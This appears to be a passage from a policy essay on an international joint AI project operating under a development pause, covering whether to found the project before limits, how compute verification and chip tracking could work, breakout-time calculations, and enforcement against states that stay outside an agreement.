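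The signatories also want evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", which would already require a joint project that tests models to move quickly. Neither document changes the pace that a project building models would need, because the labs it would have to catch can still go as fast as they like.

The two lists of signatories show who might found a joint project with a slowdown in mind. Six of the nine founding countries MacAskill proposes signed at least one of the documents: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States is the most important of the three that signed neither.

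### Which comes first, the project or the limit?

A joint project designed to operate under a pause would have to start before the pause took effect. Governments could found it before they agree on limits, wait until they have agreed, or make its speed depend on which agreements other countries and companies have signed.

**Founding the project first** gives it staff, computers and rules by the time an agreement is reached. The critic who calls a CERN for AI a distraction recommends the opposite order, with the agreement first. The nuclear precedent is the IAEA, whose statute states settled in 1956, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on the agency's inspections, took effect only in 1970. But the IAEA never built weapons, so it wasn't tempted to join the arms race while it waited. The members of a lab that builds models would spend those years comparing it with OpenAI and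 asking why it was behind.

A joint project's members would also find it harder to stop later. After two years, Leicht's project would have spent about $250 billion and might have just reached the frontier, so its members would have little enthusiasm for a halt then. The MIRI draft would let countries keep using models built before the treaty, so a government that expected such a halt would want to finish its best model before the deadline.

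**Agreeing on limits first** avoids this waste, since the members would know which training runs were legal before they bought any chips. But the agreement could take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear weapons on and off for nine years. Middle powers also can't set the timetable, so founding states that waited for a limit would depend on Washington and Beijing. A policy adviser quoted anonymously in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen", and that middle powers needed a coalition first.

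One compromise is to **tie the project's speed to signed commitments**. Its charter could restrict it to testing, safety research and adapting existing models until the main AI powers sign a limit. If they agreed on a common ceiling, the project could then build models up to it, and if they agreed on a halt, it could continue its existing work, which would still be permitted. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for their treaty, which would start with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions in stages.

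A charter like this would mainly restrain the project's own members, who would have to change the charter before they could turn the project into a racing lab. The charter would put little pressure on anyone else. A lab two years behind gives up almost nothing by promising to slow down, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have no reason to offer anything in return. A lab near the frontier would have more to offer, but it would have to race other labs to get there.

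The charter would also have to say which commitments count as a trigger. Two leading labs signed the Paris declaration, but it doesn't slow either of them. A signed cap on training compute would be a much better trigger, provided the members couldn't later dispute whether it had been met.

The conditional charter seems the best of the three options for a project whose purpose is safety. Testing, safety research and chip monitoring are useful with or without an agreement, and governments could begin all of them for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier lab. The drawback is that if nobody signs an agreement, members who also want their own frontier model will have to start later and, if Leicht is right about the cost of delay, pay much more.

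## How good must enforcement be before a project can afford to be slow?

A limit on AI development lets a joint project work slowly only if other developers obey it, or if governments stop those that don't before they overtake the project. How quickly governments have to act depends on breakout time, the time a developer outside the agreement would need to reach a forbidden level of capability. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, including the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to an AI pause.

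### What inspectors would have to see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find hidden chips.

**New chips** are the easiest to track. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow every chip from a few factories and, as a last resort, governments could halt production.

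**Existing chips** are harder to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, unusual for such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

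Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside, so they need a way to tell whether the chips in a known data centre are being used to train a banned model or only to answer customers' questions.

**Research staff** matter because the better methods they develop let a cheat use fewer chips. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

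**Stolen models** are the hardest to control. The best open-weight models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, so a state that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem.

### Which checks are ready?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, both now and after five years of serious effort. States can already verify that a partner is pooling resources as promised, because members of a shared institution usually get enough information about what it does. They can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, though according to the report this should be possible within a few years. Detailed rules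 on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then. Governments could therefore check on their own joint project today, but they couldn't verify whether a rival's data centres were secretly overtaking it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips to record either network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These three are the closest to ready because they need little new technology. The table includes other methods.

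| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Could start now | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Available now | Unreliable below about 10,000 H100s |
| Guards and cameras at data-centre gates | Chips going in or out | Under two years | Can't tell what the chips are doing |
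| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites, secret projects | Closest to ready | Accomplices may stay loyal or lie |
| Devices attached to chips | Banned training runs | Months or years | Untested against a determined state |
| Security features inside chips | Banned training runs | Some exist, new ones would take years | A great power might break them |

The estimate for guards and cameras comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which notes that the START treaty already provided for continuous monitoring of this kind.

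Harack and colleagues think that developers could design, build and install the attached devices with as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues warn that, until research has made substantial progress, states could probably get around both these devices and the features inside chips. Both could be right, since engineers might need much longer to secure a device against an intelligence agency than to build and install it.

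A state also has to prove, without revealing its secrets, that it followed the rules. Under the Oxford plan, its data centre would produce a short code that identifies each piece of data it used, such as a model or a training program, without revealing the data itself. Later, the state would bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. The codes would show that the data was genuine, the other side would run its tests there, and only the results would leave the building.

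Part of this already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected shared code and ran it on one another's private data without revealing the data. Harack considers the underlying technology good enough for commercial models, but companies didn't design it to withstand the United States or China. No one has built the neutral data centre, the part rival governments would need most.

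### Calculating breakout time

Suppose a forbidden capability needs N units of compute today, and an outsider has enough chips for only c units. If better methods make training a times as efficient each year, the compute needed after t years is N/aᵗ. The outsider can start training once that has fallen to c, so

t = ln(N/c) / ln(a)

For example, suppose the forbidden capability needs 10^27 FLOP, the level above which *A Narrow Path* would ban training. The outsider trains for 100 days and runs its chips at a third of their theoretical speed. With 3,500 H100s it can do about 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of what it needs. With 10,000 it can do about a thirtieth, and with 100,000 almost a third. The table gives the breakout time for the range of efficiency estimates discussed earlier.

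| Yearly fall in compute needed | 3,500 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 8 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 5 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 10 months | 4 months |

These times do not include the 100 days of training. The rate of efficiency gains matters about as much as the number of chips. An outsider with 3,500 chips and methods that improve 60-fold a year is as dangerous as one with 100,000 chips and methods that improve threefold a year.

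### What the formula leaves out

Efficiency might improve more slowly once an agreement takes effect, because researchers would stop publishing and have less compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, as a simplification, that progress in methods depends entirely on compute for experiments. If a ban halved the speed of progress, so that a sixfold yearly gain became 2.4-fold, every breakout time in that row would double. But one leaked method could restore some of the lost progress at once.

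The outsider could also get more chips. If it started with 3,500 and doubled its stock every year, its breakout time in the table's sixfold row would fall from 2.6 years to 1.9. It could also keep the chips in many places. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a cheat who secretly collects thousands of chips, spreads them over sites too small to report, and trains one model across them. Anyone who found one site would see only a small, apparently legal cluster. Barnett adds that leading companies are still publishing research that makes this kind of training more efficient.

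Existing models can also help build the next ones, so *AI breakout time* predicts that the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability will go faster than the fifth before it. In the formula, *a* would grow as the outsider got closer, so a calculation from today's rate would overestimate the time left.

Theft can cut the breakout time to zero if the stolen model already has the forbidden capability. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a thief can run the finished model on a few.

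Theft is a particular problem for a joint project that is exempt from the limit, because its models would be the most valuable to steal. A thief would get less from a slow project, and couldn't get a model above the limit from a project that stayed below it. Barnett doubts that governments could contain a dangerous model once it existed, and wants an agreement to stop anyone from training one. That agreement would also stop an exempt project at the limit, where its exemption would start to matter.

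### Detection plus response

The project can afford to be slow if

detection time + response time < breakout time

If governments can't meet this condition, the project needs a large enough lead to stay ahead of the outsider even after it halts for safety.

Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year, governments need six months to stop a secret programme after finding it, and they want a 90% chance of finding it in time. The table shows how quickly they would have to find such programmes on average, assuming the chance of finding one is the same each month.

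| Hidden H100s | Breakout time | Time left for detection | Average detection time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 31 months | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 24 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 8 months | 2 months | 4 weeks |

The largest programme leaves the least time, but it would draw about 100 megawatts, which would make it hard to hide. The programme with 10,000 chips may be the most troublesome, because it is near the limit of what satellites can detect and could still break out in two years.

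In the main example of Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the pause can last 19 months if each country responds to cheating immediately. If they need one month to respond, it can last only 15 months, and if they need two, only 11. Detection also has to get faster during the pause. Inspectors who need ten months to find a cheat would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, when catching up takes less than nine months.

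Monitoring just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable in Gan's example would give a slow project little protection, because inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a programme that needed 12 months to catch up.

In Gan's model, a country responds to a secret programme by restarting its own AI development. A joint project that had stayed well behind the frontier couldn't do this effectively, because it would have no lead to defend. Its members would have to shut down the secret programme or persuade a stronger country to respond.

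*AI breakout time* recommends aiming for a breakout time of two to three years, though it acknowledges that any threshold is arbitrary. Its reasoning is that slow institutions should have at least a year to react, and AI progress is so hard to predict that an estimated three years could turn out to be one. If efficiency improves threefold a year, guaranteeing three years would require governments to keep every outsider below 1/27 of the compute needed for the forbidden capability. The fraction falls to 1/216 if efficiency improves sixfold a year and 1/4,096 if it improves 16-fold.

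### Why the limit has to fall

A fixed compute limit gets weaker every year as methods improve. If an outsider at the limit is 2.6 years from being able to start training for a forbidden capability today, it will be only 1.6 years away next year. To keep this breakout time constant, governments have to lower the limit each year by the full gain in efficiency.

Each time governments lower a compute limit, violations become harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the assumptions used above, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 350,000 H100s, which anyone with satellite images could find. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, governments would have to lower a 10^27 limit to about 5 × 10^24 within three years. A 100-day run of that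 size takes about 1,600 H100s, which satellites would probably miss.

Scher and colleagues start with a limit at the bottom of the range, 10^24 FLOP. A 100-day training run of that size takes about 350 chips, so satellites would be little use for detecting violations from the beginning. But a developer who slightly exceeds such a low limit will probably still be years away from a dangerous model.

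The cuts can't go on forever. Barnett warns that controls on AI chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He thinks progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget what they know.

*AI breakout time* suggests moving everyone's starting point back as well. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority running the pause could order developers to destroy their strongest models. The essay proposes destroying GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models first, though it calls this a "gut instinct". Governments could certainly make companies stop using these models, but Barnett's problem with deletion would remain. Anyone who kept a secret copy would be ahead of everyone who had complied.

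### If a great power stays out

Governments have several tools against a country that refuses to join, and most work better against a small country than a large one.

Control of the chip supply is the most powerful enforcement tool. Belfield compares it with nuclear controls, where each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Countries that need those chips have a strong reason to accept inspections, and those that refuse would start with little compute and add to it slowly.

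Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million frontier chips to Chinese owners. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, three times what the forbidden capability requires in the example above. China would then have no breakout time if its government could take over all the chips for one run. An embargo could stop China from getting further ahead, but it couldn't restore its breakout time. The problem would be worse if the United States stayed out, because most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres.

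Trade exclusion, which MacAskill proposes for countries that refuse to join, would hurt a medium-sized country that depends on imports. A country with its own chipmakers, AI companies and a large home market could withstand it for longer, and members would also lose business by excluding it.

**Benefits for compliance**, such as the cheap models and profit shares in MacAskill's plan, appeal to a country that doesn't expect to win the race. A great power that expects to win would lose more by joining than it could gain from cheap models, unless it also feared the technology. Still, offering benefits is unlikely to start a war, and members can withdraw them from a country that cheats.

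**Sanctions and force** come last. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty lists sanctions and asset restrictions, followed by narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities involved if those fail. Signatories wouldn't have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but they would have to help with reasonable measures or at least not obstruct them.

A small country would have to take that threat seriously, but one with nuclear weapons might not. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish violations. But the same leaders could decide that a nuclear war was the more immediate danger.

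None of these tools would reliably stop a great power that had decided to build the forbidden system. A joint project facing such a power has to stay ahead of that country's best laboratory, as Intelsat for AGI is meant to do, or hope the country slows down for its own reasons.

### Could enforcement work?

Enforcement is most plausible if the United States and China both join. Most of the world's AI chips would then be inside the agreement, and outsiders could not easily build up a large stock. The two countries could allow inspections even if they distrusted each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear sites under START.

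Imperfect checks can also be more reliable in combination. If six independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a secret programme in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%. The real figure would be lower, because the methods can fail together. A small, loyal team might defeat whistleblower schemes, interviews and spies at once, and a site that inspectors don't know about has no monitoring devices.

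Harack and colleagues also deliberately chose assumptions that would make verification harder: that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods would improve quickly, and that armies would use AI for secret work. They still concluded that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Those few years are also the best argument for the other side. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 216-fold in three years. A developer with a hundredth of the necessary compute today would have enough before the inspection system was ready. Governments could start with whistleblowers, interviews and chip tracking, but these checks depend the most on luck or on records that may not exist.

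There is also no clear evidence that inspectors could find a cheat who was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They didn't study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what governments would do after finding a violation. Leaders could spend months arguing over whether the evidence justified a response, and that delay would use up the breakout time just as slow detection would.

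Barnett thinks governments may not notice when they lose the ability to enforce a limit, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He recommends that they start now by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing ways to monitor chip use. These steps wouldn't slow AI development, so governments could take them before agreeing on any limit.

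An early agreement between the United States and China could plausibly give a joint project several years to work slowly if restrictions on research kept efficiency gains near the low end of the estimates. If efficiency instead kept improving 60-fold a year, governments would have little more than a year to find and stop a cluster too small to detect by satellite.
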